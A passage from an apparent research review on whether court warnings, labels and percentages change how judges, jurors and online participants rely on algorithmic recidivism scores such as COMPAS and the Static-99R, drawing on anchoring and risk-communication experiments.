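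The second experiment did measure how much weight workers gave the scores. It used the same 40 defendants, but one group of workers saw each COMPAS score lowered by three points and the other saw it raised by three, with limits at 0 and 10. The group that saw lowered scores gave the defendants an average risk rating of 3.88, and the group that saw raised scores gave them 5.96.

The altered scores moved the average rating by 2.08 points. The scores shown to the two groups were never more than six points apart, so the ratings moved by at least 35 percent of the difference. Some of this movement was reasonable, because a risk score deserves some weight. Whether or not all of it was justified, the movement was large enough that an effective warning could have reduced it substantially.

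The first experiment varied the disclaimer and reported accuracy. The second varied the score and reported ratings, but none of its participants saw a disclaimer. To test whether a disclaimer reduces a score's influence, researchers would need four groups, with low and high scores each shown with and without the disclaimer. They could then check whether the disclaimer narrowed the gap in average ratings between the low-score and high-score groups.

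### How often a prediction changes someone's mind

A warning can only remove influence that a score already has. Before their work on warnings, two of the same researchers and a colleague measured that influence in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019). They recruited 103 Americans online, about three-quarters of whom confirmed that they had served on a jury. Each participant read fifty short profiles of Florida defendants and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. The participant then saw a computer program's prediction and could change the answer.

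The program was a simple statistical model that the researchers had fitted to ProPublica's data. They chose it over COMPAS because the exact meaning of a COMPAS score isn't public, whereas their model predicted the event they were asking about. Its predictions were correct for 68 percent of defendants, close to the accuracy of COMPAS.

Participants changed only 390 of their 5,150 answers, or fewer than 8 percent. They switched to the program's answer in 340 of these cases and away from it in the other 50. Their accuracy rose from 60.2 to 61.6 percent, which was still lower than the program's.

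This is partly because they already agreed with the program in 72 percent of cases before seeing its prediction. The figures differ considerably between the two kinds of prediction.

| Program's prediction | Total answers | Participant disagreed before seeing it | Participant disagreed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 1,648 | 309 | 229 |
| Will not reoffend | 3,502 | 1,149 | 939 |

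In most disagreements, participants expected a defendant to reoffend and the program did not. When the program predicted reoffending, participants had usually predicted it already. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that advice had a stronger effect when it predicted no new crime, and such advice did change more answers in total. But it also contradicted participants far more often. Disagreements fell by 18 percent when the program predicted no new crime and by 26 percent when it predicted reoffending, so these figures don't suggest that people are especially reluctant to accept an unfavourable prediction.

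A warning about high scores could therefore have changed only a few answers. When the program predicted a new crime, 81 percent of answers agreed with it without the advice, and 86 percent did with it. A warning that made participants ignore the program would have changed about five answers in a hundred. One that halved the program's influence would have changed two or three, and a modest experiment could easily miss a change that small.

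But the count of changed answers understates how much the advice affected people, because a high score can make someone surer of a view she already holds. When the program's prediction matched a participant's first prediction, the participant ended up about one point more confident, on a scale from 1 to 7, than when it didn't. The ratings in the Mechanical Turk experiment could also change more easily, since a rating can rise by a point or two without crossing from no to yes. And those workers saw the score from the start, so they had no earlier answer to defend.

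Every participant also read, at the start and with each prediction, that the program was correct for 68 percent of defendants. The researchers acknowledge that this might have discouraged people from using the advice. They defend the choice partly by saying that the Wisconsin court requires judges to receive such information, but the court's notice contains no accuracy figure. Because every group saw the figure, the experiment can't show whether stating it made any difference.

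There is some evidence that participants departed from the program in the right cases. The researchers judged how difficult each case was from the defendant's COMPAS score, which participants never saw, and treated scores near the middle of the scale as the hardest. When the program predicted a new crime, participants' agreement fell by about five percentage points with each step towards the middle, where it is sensible to doubt a prediction. For the easiest cases, the researchers estimated from their model that participants agreed with a prediction of reoffending 98 percent of the time when it was right and 86 percent when it was wrong. However, the difference between right and wrong predictions was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for other differences among the fifty cases.

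This makes the later result with graphical warnings more worrying. People who see only the profile and the prediction already seem to trust the program less when a case is unclear, and a forceful warning may override that judgment instead of improving it. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the two experiments measured reliance in different ways.

### What feedback and money changed

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues ran two more experiments to see whether people would use the advice more if they could learn from experience or had something to lose. In the first, participants found out after each case whether the defendant had reoffended. This made no detectable difference to how often they changed their answers, and neither did whether the program had been mostly right or mostly wrong in the early cases. Each version had only 20 participants, so the results rule out only a large effect.

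In the second experiment, the researchers paid people according to their answers. One group gained 20 pence for each correct prediction and lost 20 pence for each mistake, but used the program's advice no more than people without the incentive. Two other groups earned money for agreeing with the program, whether or not it was right. They changed their answers about twice as often, in roughly 14 to 16 percent of cases. The group with the stronger of these two incentives was also the most accurate of all, at 64.5 percent, because its members followed a program that predicted better than they did.

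Two further groups faced unequal penalties. One lost 50 pence for predicting a new crime that didn't happen, but only 10 pence for failing to predict one that did. Even before they saw the program's advice, these participants were about seven percentage points less likely to predict reoffending than people without an incentive. The researchers reversed the penalties for the other group, and its participants became about eleven points more likely to predict reoffending.

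These participants learned nothing new about the defendants or the program. They changed their answers because the consequences of each kind of mistake had changed, as people should when they act only above a certain level of risk. The Wisconsin warnings don't change those consequences, which may help explain why Engel and Grgić-Hlača found effects on estimates and confidence but not on bail decisions.

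### Whether the results apply to judges

None of the experiments recruited judges, and none of the participants was deciding a real case. A judge has legal training and a full case file, and *Loomis* requires her to name other factors that independently support the sentence. She might take a warning from a supreme court more seriously than an online worker takes a line of text under a profile.

*A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022) offers some support for this objection. It compared crowdworkers with participants the researchers had specifically targeted. Algorithmic support generally made predictions more accurate, but the gains were statistically significant only for the targeted participants. In focus groups, people who used a risk tool at work rejected full automation but valued the tool for training, consistency and checking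 their predictions in difficult cases. If people with a relevant background use scores differently, they may also respond differently to warnings about those scores.

*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) accepts that participants in such studies differ from experts, notably because they make predictions rather than decisions, but argues that their behaviour can still reveal general patterns in how people work with algorithms. There is some reason to expect judges to share these patterns, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list controlled experiments in which professional judges neglected base rates and let the wording of a problem affect their answers. Legal training did not prevent these errors, and it may not make judges better at lowering their estimates in response to a vague warning.

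Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also defend the use of lay people by arguing that judges differ in their experience with risk tools and their attitudes to detention, which could distort the comparison. This is not very convincing. If researchers assign judges to groups at random, such differences should balance out, as they do for lay people, and with enough judges they would only make the estimates less precise. *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020) shows that such a study is possible. It randomly assigned 340 judges with sentencing experience to one of four case descriptions and asked them to sentence the defendant, to test whether risk information had different effects for richer and poorer defendants.

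Another weakness is that nobody went to jail because of a participant's answer. Payment for accuracy in the 2019 experiments improved neither people's predictions nor their use of the advice, which suggests that lack of effort wasn't the problem. But a few pence per answer is very different from what a judge faces. She may hear about it when someone she released commits a crime, but she can't find out whether someone she detained would have done so. Her position is closer to that of the participants who were penalised most for missing a new crime, and they predicted reoffending more often. Real consequences might therefore make judges less willing to release people with high scores, even when the scores come with a warning.

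Engel and Grgić-Hlača also divided their 878 participants among many versions of the experiment, so each comparison involved far fewer people. Predictions rarely changed anyone's answer in the 2019 study, so an effect on bail could have been too small for these comparisons to detect. A court should still care about small effects. If a high prediction changes five answers in every hundred, it affects 50 of every thousand people the tool flags, some of whom would not have reoffended.

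Participants may also have taken the warnings seriously and changed their risk estimates, but not by enough to change whether they would deny bail. Even then, the warnings would have failed as a safeguard, because a defendant gains nothing from a lower risk estimate if he stays in jail anyway.

Nobody appears to have repeated Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment in the five years since they published it, or to have tested the Wisconsin warnings on judges under controlled conditions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 account of laboratory work on algorithmic advice includes no experiment on warnings. The court wrote the warnings for sentencing judges in Wisconsin, who have received them with COMPAS reports since 2016, but the best evidence about their effect still comes from jurors deciding about bail.

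## Why a number keeps its influence after it has been qualified

Engel and Grgić-Hlača's participants read the Wisconsin cautions, changed their estimates of risk, and then made much the same bail decisions as people who hadn't read them. Psychologists have proposed several causes for results like this, mostly in research that doesn't involve algorithms. The causes matter because they require different remedies. A better notice would help a judge who overrates a score because she doesn't know its limits, but not one who follows it because she fears blame for releasing the wrong person.

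### Anchoring on a number known to be random

Anchoring can happen even when people know that a number is uninformative. In the best-known demonstration, from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people spin a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, then asked for a best estimate. People who saw 65 gave higher estimates than those who saw 10.

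In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack gave junior lawyers the file of a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. Each lawyer threw dice to determine the prosecutor's sentencing demand. The researchers had loaded the dice so that the demand was always either three or nine months on probation. The lawyers said whether it was too low, too high or just right, and then chose a sentence themselves. Those who had thrown nine months chose longer sentences than those who had thrown three, although 79 percent of the participants called the number irrelevant to their decision.

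*Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) also describes a companion experiment with practising judges and prosecutors, who averaged thirteen years' experience. They read in the instructions that the demand was random, rather than throwing dice, and it still affected their sentences. In other experiments by the same group, judges gave longer sentences after a journalist's question that mentioned three years rather than one, or after a spectator shouted "Give him five years in jail!" rather than "Set him free!" Experienced judges were as susceptible as junior lawyers and more certain of their decisions.

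One explanation is that people test the number before they reject it. To decide whether nine months is too long, a lawyer looks for facts that would justify it, such as the eleven earlier thefts, and those facts are still on her mind when she chooses a sentence. A high risk score could likewise lead a judge to look for signs of danger in the file. A caution would then come too late, because it casts doubt on the score but not on the facts the score brought to mind. A rival theory is that an anchor changes only how people convert their view of the case into a number, not the view itself. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, conclude that the evidence doesn't favour either theory.

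Their meta-analysis pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them lawyers, judges or law students. The answers of people who saw a high number and people who saw a low one differed by an average of 0.91 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person from the first group would give a higher answer than one from the second about 74 percent of the time. The figure may be too high, because the researchers found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. In the dice experiment alone, the gap was 0.80 standard deviations, but only 52 lawyers took part, so the true effect could range from slight to very large.

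Direct replications of the dice experiment are hard to find, and broader evidence gives some reason to doubt its result. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results from many fields, reports a large average effect even after correcting for unpublished studies, but the effect shrinks or disappears when the number is random. So there is good evidence that numbers in a case file influence legal decisions, but the evidence that dice rolls influence them is weaker.

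The doubts about dice matter less for risk scores, which aren't random. In one small experiment included in the legal meta-analysis, judgments made after high and low numbers differed by 1.49 standard deviations when the number was relevant to the case and by 0.74 when it was not. Part of the larger gap may be justified, since people should give more weight to relevant numbers.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports weaker or no effects when the anchor measures something different from the answer. The lawyers saw a number of months and answered in months, but a COMPAS score of 8 out of 10 isn't a length of sentence. Anchoring should therefore affect a judge's estimate of risk more than her choice of sentence. She might, for example, read 8 out of 10 as roughly an 80 percent risk, although the scale shows only a rank.

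Telling people in advance that a number might bias them does not seem to help much. Englich cites a 1996 study by Wilson and colleagues in which forewarning did not reduce anchoring. Epley and Gilovich reported an exception for starting points that people think of themselves, as when someone asked for the boiling point of water on Everest starts from 100°C and works down. But this exception has not replicated well. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one failed attempt to repeat their 2006 study and one with mixed results. The mixed one, *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects* (Röseler, Bögler and colleagues, 2024), concluded that forewarning did not change the size of anchoring effects. The exception wouldn't apply to a risk score anyway, because the judge gets the score from someone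 else.

Other remedies may work better than warnings. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* finds smaller effects in studies that tried to counteract the bias, but those attempts can involve much more than a warning, such as having people list reasons why the number might be wrong.

### Evidence that people know to be false

People may also absorb a claim without using what they know about its reliability, which psychologists call metacognitive myopia. Pantazi, Klein and Kissine (2020), in *Is justice blind or myopic?*, tested this by telling people outright that some of the evidence was false.

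Participants listened to reports of two armed robberies. In each report, one voice read 27 true statements about the crime and another voice, of the opposite sex, read seven false ones. The researchers told participants beforehand which voice to disbelieve and that its statements came from unrelated cases. The false statements made one defendant look worse, for example by suggesting that he was a regular offender, and the other look better, for example by suggesting that he was sorry. The true evidence was about equally serious in both reports, so anyone who ignored the false voice should have judged the two men similarly.

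In the first study, the 71 students judged the man with the aggravating false evidence almost a point more severely on a ten-point scale. The second study tested 42 professional judges, who had been on the bench for nearly ten years on average. They were also harsher on him, and proposed a prison term more than a year longer.

The difference in prison terms is less reliable than it looks. Before calculating it, the researchers dropped 13 answers as outliers, all for the man with the mitigating false evidence and nearly a third of the terms judges proposed for him. The remaining answers averaged 1.18 years and no term can be shorter than zero, so most of the dropped answers were probably long, and removing them would have widened the gap. The judges' overall severity scores partly depend on the same exclusion.

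The memory test doesn't have this problem. Judges misremembered 25 percent of the false statements as true, but only 5 percent of the true statements as false. Judges who misremembered more false statements as true also tended to show a larger gap between their two sentences. So false statements may keep their influence partly because people remember a statement but forget which voice it came from.

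A judge with a COMPAS report has one advantage over the participants, who heard each report only once, because the Wisconsin notice stays in the file beside the score and can be reread. But the participants' instruction was much easier to follow. They knew exactly which statements to disregard and that the right weight for them was zero, whereas the Wisconsin notice doesn't specify how much weight the score should get.

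To test whether expecting to justify a decision improves it, Pantazi and colleagues also told some of the students that they would have to explain their judgments on camera. This did not detectably reduce the influence of the false evidence, and students who were told this before listening were worse than the control group at telling true statements from false ones. With only about 24 students in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that requiring judges to name other factors that support the sentence, as *Loomis* does, solves the problem.

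The *Loomis* ban on using scores to decide on imprisonment resembles a court's instruction to a jury to disregard inadmissible evidence it has heard. According to Pantazi and colleagues' review of earlier research, experiments consistently find that such evidence still affects both jurors and judges. In two comparisons from a 2005 study by Wistrich and colleagues, included in Bystranowski and colleagues' meta-analysis, a figure in inadmissible evidence shifted damages by 0.58 and 0.86 standard deviations.

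People might fail to follow these instructions because they can't or because they don't want to. A juror who learns that the defendant confessed to his own lawyer may think it would be wrong to acquit a guilty man, even if the conversation was privileged. Pantazi and colleagues used false evidence to rule out this motive, since nobody has a good reason to rely on a statement they know is false. The motive is hard to rule out with risk scores. A high score does carry information about the chance of a new arrest, and a judge who wants to protect the public may not see why she should ignore it. Learning more about the tool's accuracy might even persuade her that she is right.

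### Raising an estimate and lowering it

A caution about a high score is meant to lower people's estimates of the risk, and people may resist lowering them. The usual evidence is an experiment by Scurich and Krauss (2013), in *The Effect of Adjusted Actuarial Risk Assessment on Mock-Jurors' Decisions*. They asked 362 American adults whether to commit a man as a sexually violent predator, which would mean confining him indefinitely after his prison term. He was near the end of ten years in prison for molesting his daughter and stepdaughter.

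Some participants read the result of the Static-99, a tool that calculates the risk of sexual reoffending by formula. Others read a psychologist's opinion, both, or neither. The psychologist considered the same risk factors as the tool and never gave a reason for agreeing or disagreeing with it. The table shows the percentage of participants who voted to commit the man.

| Psychologist's opinion | No tool result | Tool says low risk | Tool says high risk |
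|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 78% | 100% |
| Low risk | 76% | 59% | 88% |
| High risk | 87% | 85% | 92% |

Scurich and Krauss compared cases where the psychologist agreed with the tool to cases where he disagreed. When the tool rated the risk low, 59 percent voted to commit if he agreed and 85 percent if he thought the risk was high. When the tool rated the risk high, 92 percent voted to commit if he agreed and 88 percent if he thought the risk was low. They concluded that only upward adjustments affected the votes.

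Comparing the psychologist's adjustments with the tool's result alone is more relevant to warnings, because a court that adds a caution starts from the score alone, not from a score that an expert has endorsed. In this comparison, his downward adjustment reduced commitments from 100 to 88 percent, and his upward adjustment raised them from 78 to 85 percent. If anything, the downward adjustment had the larger effect, but neither difference is precise because each cell had only about 40 people. The article's statistical test for the high-risk column doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because the printed test value corresponds to a probability of about 3 percent, while the article reports 21 percent.

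Even with no expert assessment, 89 percent of people voted to commit this man, so a high score could raise that share only slightly.

Participants rated the tool's assessment at 8.5 on a scale from 0 to 10 when it indicated high risk and 6.4 when it indicated low risk, although the method was the same. The difference appeared among people who voted to commit but not among the smaller number who voted to release. Scurich and Krauss call this motivated reasoning, meaning that people accept or reject information according to whether it supports the outcome they want. If they are right, a judge who already wants to detain someone will find reasons to dismiss a caution about that person's high score.

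More charitably, someone who thinks a man is dangerous because of what he has done can reasonably doubt a tool that rates him low risk, just as she would doubt a thermometer that gave a low reading for a feverish child. Participants gave their ratings after they had voted, so the ratings can't distinguish this kind of doubt from motivated reasoning.

Unlike mock jurors, judges also have a reason to treat the two directions differently. If a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, the victim, the press and her opponents at the next election may all hold her responsible. If she detains someone who would have done nothing, there is no event to report. A high score adds to this pressure because, after a crime, anyone can look up the file and see that she released the man despite it.

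Fear of blame can cancel a warning's effect on a decision, even when a judge understands the warning. Suppose she thinks a mistaken release and a mistaken detention are equally bad, so she detains anyone whose risk she puts above 50 percent. A stated error rate lowers her estimate for one man from 72 to 46 percent, and she releases him. Now suppose the prospect of public criticism makes a mistaken release twice as bad for her as a mistaken detention. Her threshold falls to 33 percent, so she detains him with the same estimate of 46 percent.

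This argument rests on incentives, and the experiments so far support it only indirectly. Participants predicted more crime when Grgić-Hlača and colleagues fined them more for missing a new crime than for wrongly predicting one. If blame has the same effect on judges, they should override scores to detain people more often than to release them. A warning might also help for a reason unrelated to accuracy, since a judge who faces criticism could point out that the court itself had told her not to rely on the score.

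### Risk compared with other aims

A judge deciding bail has to consider the risk that the defendant will commit a crime, his legal innocence, and the chance that he will lose his job or home if she detains him. A risk score puts a number on only the first of these. Green and Chen reported in a 2021 paper on high-stakes government decisions that showing people a risk assessment can change how much they care about risk relative to other aims.

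A warning about a score's accuracy wouldn't change how much risk a judge is willing to accept. It might lower her estimate of one man's risk, but if seeing the score has also made her detain people at lower levels of risk, she may still detain him.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 people on Mechanical Turk to estimate the chance that real defendants would be arrested or miss court if released before trial. About half also saw a prediction from a statistical model that was roughly as accurate as the tools courts use. Across defendants, seeing the prediction moved people's average estimate a mean of 61 percent of the way towards it.

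This influence was useful overall. Showing the prediction reduced the false positive rate from 17.7 to 14.8 percent, and the model alone would have had a rate of 10.1 percent. A warning that made people ignore the model would therefore have made them wrongly expect trouble from more defendants.

The experiment also provides evidence against a general reluctance to lower estimates. Across all defendants, the model's influence did not differ significantly depending on whether its prediction was higher or lower than people's unaided estimates. But the participants only made predictions and didn't decide what should happen to anyone, so a reluctance that comes from the consequences of release would not have shown up.

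The defendant's race affected how far people moved toward the model's prediction only when it was higher than they expected. They then moved 68 percent of the way for black defendants and 54 percent for white defendants, compared with about 60 percent for both when the prediction was lower than they expected. The gap was small in absolute terms, since high predictions raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. That difference was not significant at the usual 5 percent level in Green and Chen's main comparison.

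People seemed to respond partly to race and partly to previous convictions, which were more common among the black defendants. The model had already taken convictions into account, so participants who responded to them were counting them twice. The Wisconsin notice warns that the tool may be biased against minority offenders, but it doesn't warn judges that they may use the same score differently for black and white defendants, a problem that would remain even if the tool were unbiased.

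### Risk scores and judgments of guilt

A high score could also influence decisions unrelated to future risk. In American trials, the jury normally reaches a verdict before anyone presents a risk assessment. Belgian and Dutch courts have no separate sentencing stage, so the people who decide on guilt may already know that an expert considers the defendant likely to reoffend. *Justice at Risk?* (De Beuf, van Es and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that tested whether this knowledge affects the verdict.

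All participants read about a man accused of beating a stranger and leaving him paralysed. The man denied it, and the evidence was inconclusive. One group read that a risk assessment had rated him low risk, another read that it had rated him high risk, and a third read nothing about risk. The rating came from a professional who had considered twenty factors, not from an algorithm.

In the first experiment, with 368 Belgian students, 79 percent of the high-risk group found the defendant guilty, compared with 70 percent of the low-risk group and 73 percent of those who had no risk information. These differences were not statistically significant. The risk rating also had no significant effect on verdicts in two further experiments, one with 236 Dutch students and one with 75 Belgian adults eligible for jury service. Nor did it have a detectable effect on how incriminating participants in those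 two experiments found the witness statements and the identification.

The risk rating affected only how much the students in the first experiment believed the man's denial. On a scale from 1 to 10, the denial's credibility averaged 4.2 in the low-risk group, 3.5 in the group given no risk information and 3.3 in the high-risk group. A low rating made the denial more believable, but a high rating did not make it significantly less believable than no rating.

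These results don't rule out an effect on verdicts. In the first experiment, the odds of a guilty verdict in the high-risk group could plausibly have been anywhere from slightly lower than in the low-risk group to almost three times as high. The other two experiments had fewer participants than the researchers had calculated they needed. None of the participants were judges, who decide all criminal cases in the Netherlands. But for now, there is little reason to think that high scores keep their influence by making people look guilty.

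The question also matters in the United States, where most convictions come from guilty pleas. De Beuf and colleagues note that prosecutors and defence lawyers sometimes have risk information during plea negotiations. If a high score makes a prosecutor more certain of a defendant's guilt, she may press him harder to plead guilty. If he does, there will be no trial at which the rules would have kept the score from the jury.

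### Which causes more information could address

Anchoring and metacognitive myopia both predict that a longer or clearer caution will achieve little, because people respond to the number even when they know they shouldn't. But both allow that information in another form could help. If people pay more attention to a figure than to remarks about it, a court could replace the word "high" and a paragraph about the tool's limits with the rearrest rate for the high band.

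If motivated reasoning is the cause, information will help mainly when it supports what the judge already wants to do. If judges follow scores because they fear blame, information about accuracy will have little effect unless it also gives them some protection from criticism. If scores make judges care more about risk, more detail about the score could strengthen that effect by keeping their attention on danger. Information about how detention would harm the defendant would be more useful.

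Engel and Grgić-Hlača's results suggest that the main obstacle arises after people have estimated the risk. The Wisconsin cautions changed participants' estimates, but they should have had little effect on them if anchoring or metacognitive myopia were the main obstacle. Fear of blame can't be the explanation either, because nobody was going to blame an anonymous online participant for a crime. Having a prediction in front of them may have made participants care more about risk. Or the changes in their estimates may have been too small to affect their decisions, in which case more precise information could still change decisions in close cases.

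## How labels, percentages and frequencies change judgments of risk

A court can tell a judge what a high score means, without a warning, by stating how many people with that score were arrested again. Researchers have tested this by describing the same person with the same risk in different ways. Percentages often lower people's estimates of the risk, though seldom all the way to the stated figure, and they have affected decisions much less.

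### Officials who saw the rearrest rate

Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues (2016) ran the experiment with the most relevant participants, reported in *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania*. They recruited 24 judges, 57 prosecutors, 30 public defenders, 73 probation officers and 16 other court staff. Each participant read one-page summaries of six real cases and estimated the chance that each offender would be arrested within three years of release. Participants then saw each offender's score on a scale from 0 to 14 and the percentage of past offenders at each score who were arrested again, and made a second estimate.

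| Case | Rearrest rate for this score | Average estimate before | Average estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary 1 | 69% | 72.0% | 73.5% |
| Theft 2 | 69% | 75.8% | 76.7% |
| Burglary 2 | 47% | 63.7% | 61.2% |
| Drugs 1 | 33% | 47.6% | 44.6% |
| Theft 1 | 26% | 34.9% | 31.4% |
| Drugs 2 | 26% | 63.7% | 50.1% |

Participants' initial estimates were above the actual rate in every case, by about 15 percentage points on average, and their later estimates were about three points lower on average. The drops in the last four rows were statistically significant, but the small rises for the two highest scores were not.

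The percentages did not lower estimates for the people with high scores. But participants had little to correct, because their estimates for those two offenders had started only three and seven points above the rate, and they had to answer in bands ten points wide. The experiment can't show whether percentages would lower an estimate that started at 90 percent.

After seeing the same 26 percent rate for the drug offender and the thief, participants still put the drug offender's risk at 50 percent and the thief's at 31. They may have had good reasons to rate the two differently, because the summaries covered employment, mental health and drug use, which the scale doesn't take into account. Or they may just have stayed close to their first estimates, since they left 55 percent of all estimates unchanged.

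No group estimated twice without seeing a score, so some of the change could come from being asked again. That is unlikely to explain all of it, since the largest drop came where the first estimate was furthest from the rate. A more serious gap is that participants chose a sentence only after seeing the score, so Ruback and colleagues can't show whether the percentages changed any sentences.

Participants also saw different amounts of detail. Some got only the total score, while others also saw the points behind it, and the rearrest rates came in either a table or a graph. The extra detail had no significant effect on estimates. Using a graph instead of a table changed estimates only for the two burglaries, and in opposite directions. But participants clearly preferred the full breakdown and the graph, so asking officials which format they like is a poor way to find out which one changes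 their judgment.

### Labels compared with percentages

Everyone in the Pennsylvania experiment saw a percentage, so it couldn't show how people interpret a label alone. In *Communicating violence risk during testimony*, Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues (2019) compared labels with percentages. They had 155 people who had served on criminal juries listen to an expert's testimony about a hypothetical defendant. The expert had used the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a tool that estimates the chance of future violence. Each juror heard either a "medium risk" label, a percentage, a description of the treatment and supervision the man needed, or all three.

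The jurors who heard no percentage gave the highest estimates, far above the expert's. Those who heard both the label and the percentage did not overestimate in this way, so a court may get the benefit of the percentage without removing the label. Some groups also saw a bar chart and heard a medical example meant to explain base rates, but neither made any difference.

The benefit was limited to the periods the expert had mentioned, according to *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, Palo Alto University's summary of the study. When jurors judged the man's risk beyond those periods, they gave high estimates whichever format they had heard. The meaning of a percentage depends on the length of time it covers. *Adherence of Internet-Based Cancer Risk Assessment Tools to Best Practices* gives the example of a 7 percent risk of breast cancer, which is high for the next five years but low for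 a lifetime. A judge who is thinking about the rest of a man's life could similarly misread a two-year rearrest rate.

Percentages helped less in two other experiments by an overlapping team, reported in *Does the Format of the Message Affect What Is Heard?* (Batastini, Hoeffner and colleagues, 2019). In the first, the expert put the defendant's risk of reoffending at 17 percent within seven years and 31 percent within ten, but the 103 former jurors' estimates ranged from about 40 to 62 percent. Jurors who heard figures gave the lowest ratings but still overestimated the risk. In the second, 199 people, mostly undergraduates, heard figures with various kinds of added explanation. They also overestimated the risk, though by slightly less.

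Neither team tested the label "high", but Jorge Varela and colleagues did in 2014, using the Static-99R, a revision of the Static-99 that scores age differently. According to Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports*, 211 people reporting for jury duty read about a sexual offender with a score of either 1 or 6. One group read a label, "low risk" or "high risk". Another read how his risk compared with that of a typical sexual offender. The third read what percentage of men with his score were arrested again for a sexual offence within five years, which was 9.4 percent for a score of 1 and 31.2 percent for a score of 6. Everyone then rated how likely he was to reoffend, how dangerous he was, and how strictly he should be supervised.

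People who read the percentage rated the man with a score of 6 0.68 standard deviations lower than people who read "high risk" did. But people who read percentages also rated the two men almost identically, even though men with the higher score were more than three times as likely to have a new arrest. The lower ratings look like the effect a safeguard should have, but they came largely from people ignoring the score rather than correcting the weight they gave it.

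Krauss, Cook and Klapatch (2018), in *Risk assessment communication difficulties*, found a similar pattern in verdicts. Their mock jurors heard a Static-99R result at one of four risk levels, then decided whether to commit a man as a sexually violent predator. Higher risk levels led to more votes for commitment when the expert stated the risk in words, but made no detectable difference when he gave numbers.

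A later adaptation of Varela's experiment did not find this pattern. Lehmann, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Same Score, Different Audience, Different Message*, used updated figures for the Static-99R and recruited 166 people from the general population. Participants rated risk higher when the score was higher, and whether they read a label, a percentage or a comparison made no significant difference. The sample was small for detecting such a difference, so the result doesn't refute the earlier one, but it gives reason to doubt that percentages generally make people ignore a score.

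Lehmann and colleagues also measured participants' attitudes to sexual offenders, their authoritarianism, and how much they enjoy careful thinking. Adding these measures to the analysis raised the share of variation in ratings that it explained from 9 to 34 percent. Participants' existing views of sexual offenders seem to have mattered much more than how the researchers worded the result.

### Why "high risk" suggests more than its number

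Readers who see only a label have to supply their own percentage, and they often start from a belief that is far too high. In *'He seems odd'* (2021), 427 online participants estimated how likely someone convicted of a sexual offence is to commit another. Their average answer was 66 percent, whereas studies that follow such people find rates of 5 to 15 percent. Someone who thinks that two in three sexual offenders reoffend will probably take "high risk" to mean more than two in three. On the Static-99R, a score of 6 corresponded to a rate of 31.2 percent, which is high only compared with other sexual offenders.

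Even a label of moderate risk may not change what people already believe. *'He seems odd'* describes a 2014 experiment by Scurich and Krauss in which some participants heard an expert rate a man as a moderate risk and others heard no testimony about risk. Participants' estimates averaged nearly 74 percent, with no significant difference between these groups.

People's estimates can differ from official rates without being mistaken. Varela and colleagues gave people the percentage of men with a new arrest but asked how likely the man was to commit a new offence. A juror who thinks that many sexual offences never lead to an arrest could accept the 31.2 percent figure and still give a higher estimate. The difference between arrests and offences can't explain why people who read 9.4 percent gave almost the same ratings as people who read 31.2 percent.

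People may also take a label as advice. Most readers cannot judge whether a 31 percent chance of a new sexual offence is a lot, but they can infer from the word "high" that someone who knows the tool thinks it is. Krauss and colleagues' mock jurors hardly distinguished the four levels and seemed to sort them into "low" and "high", as people might if they were looking for advice.

That advice is questionable because Northpointe based its bands largely on how people in a comparison group scored, not on a judgment by experts of how much risk justifies detention. Other developers draw their lines elsewhere. *Improving Our Risk Communication* (Blais, Babchishin and Hanson, 2021) describes a study that ranked 468 men with a history of sexual offending on five tools. Fewer than 5 percent of the men were rated high risk on all five tools or low risk on all five. In another comparison, pairs of tools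 put people in the same category between 23 and 71 percent of the time. A man's label can therefore depend heavily on which tool his county uses.

The label for a given score can also change. Varela and colleagues called a Static-99R score of 1 "low risk" and a score of 6 "high risk". The newer categories listed in *Long Term Recidivism Rates Among Individuals at High Risk to Sexually Reoffend* label the same scores "average risk" and "well above average risk". The new wording at least makes clear that the tool compares people with one another.

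*Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* notes that professionals, too, vary widely in how they interpret the same label. In health research, *What Is My Cancer Risk?* similarly reports that a "small" risk can mean 2 percent to one person and 10 percent to another.

Blais and colleagues favour keeping labels but giving each one a fixed meaning. They tested a system with five levels, where the chance of a new conviction within two years is less than 5 percent at the lowest level and at least 85 percent at the highest. When other researchers applied such levels to two related tools for sexual offending, both tools put the same person in the same category more often than they had under their old labels. But a judge who has never seen the definitions would still have to guess what "level four" means.

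Choosing the format also gives report writers some influence over how readers judge risk. *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases* (Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 109 experts who evaluate people for commitment, and found that they reported and interpreted scores differently depending on whether they usually worked for the prosecution or the defence. Requiring every report to state the reoffending rate for the score would leave less room for such differences.

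### Counting people instead of giving a percentage

Natural frequencies are counts of people from a group of known size, such as the 180 of 390 defendants in the earlier worked case. They are most useful when a judge would otherwise have to apply Bayes' rule herself.

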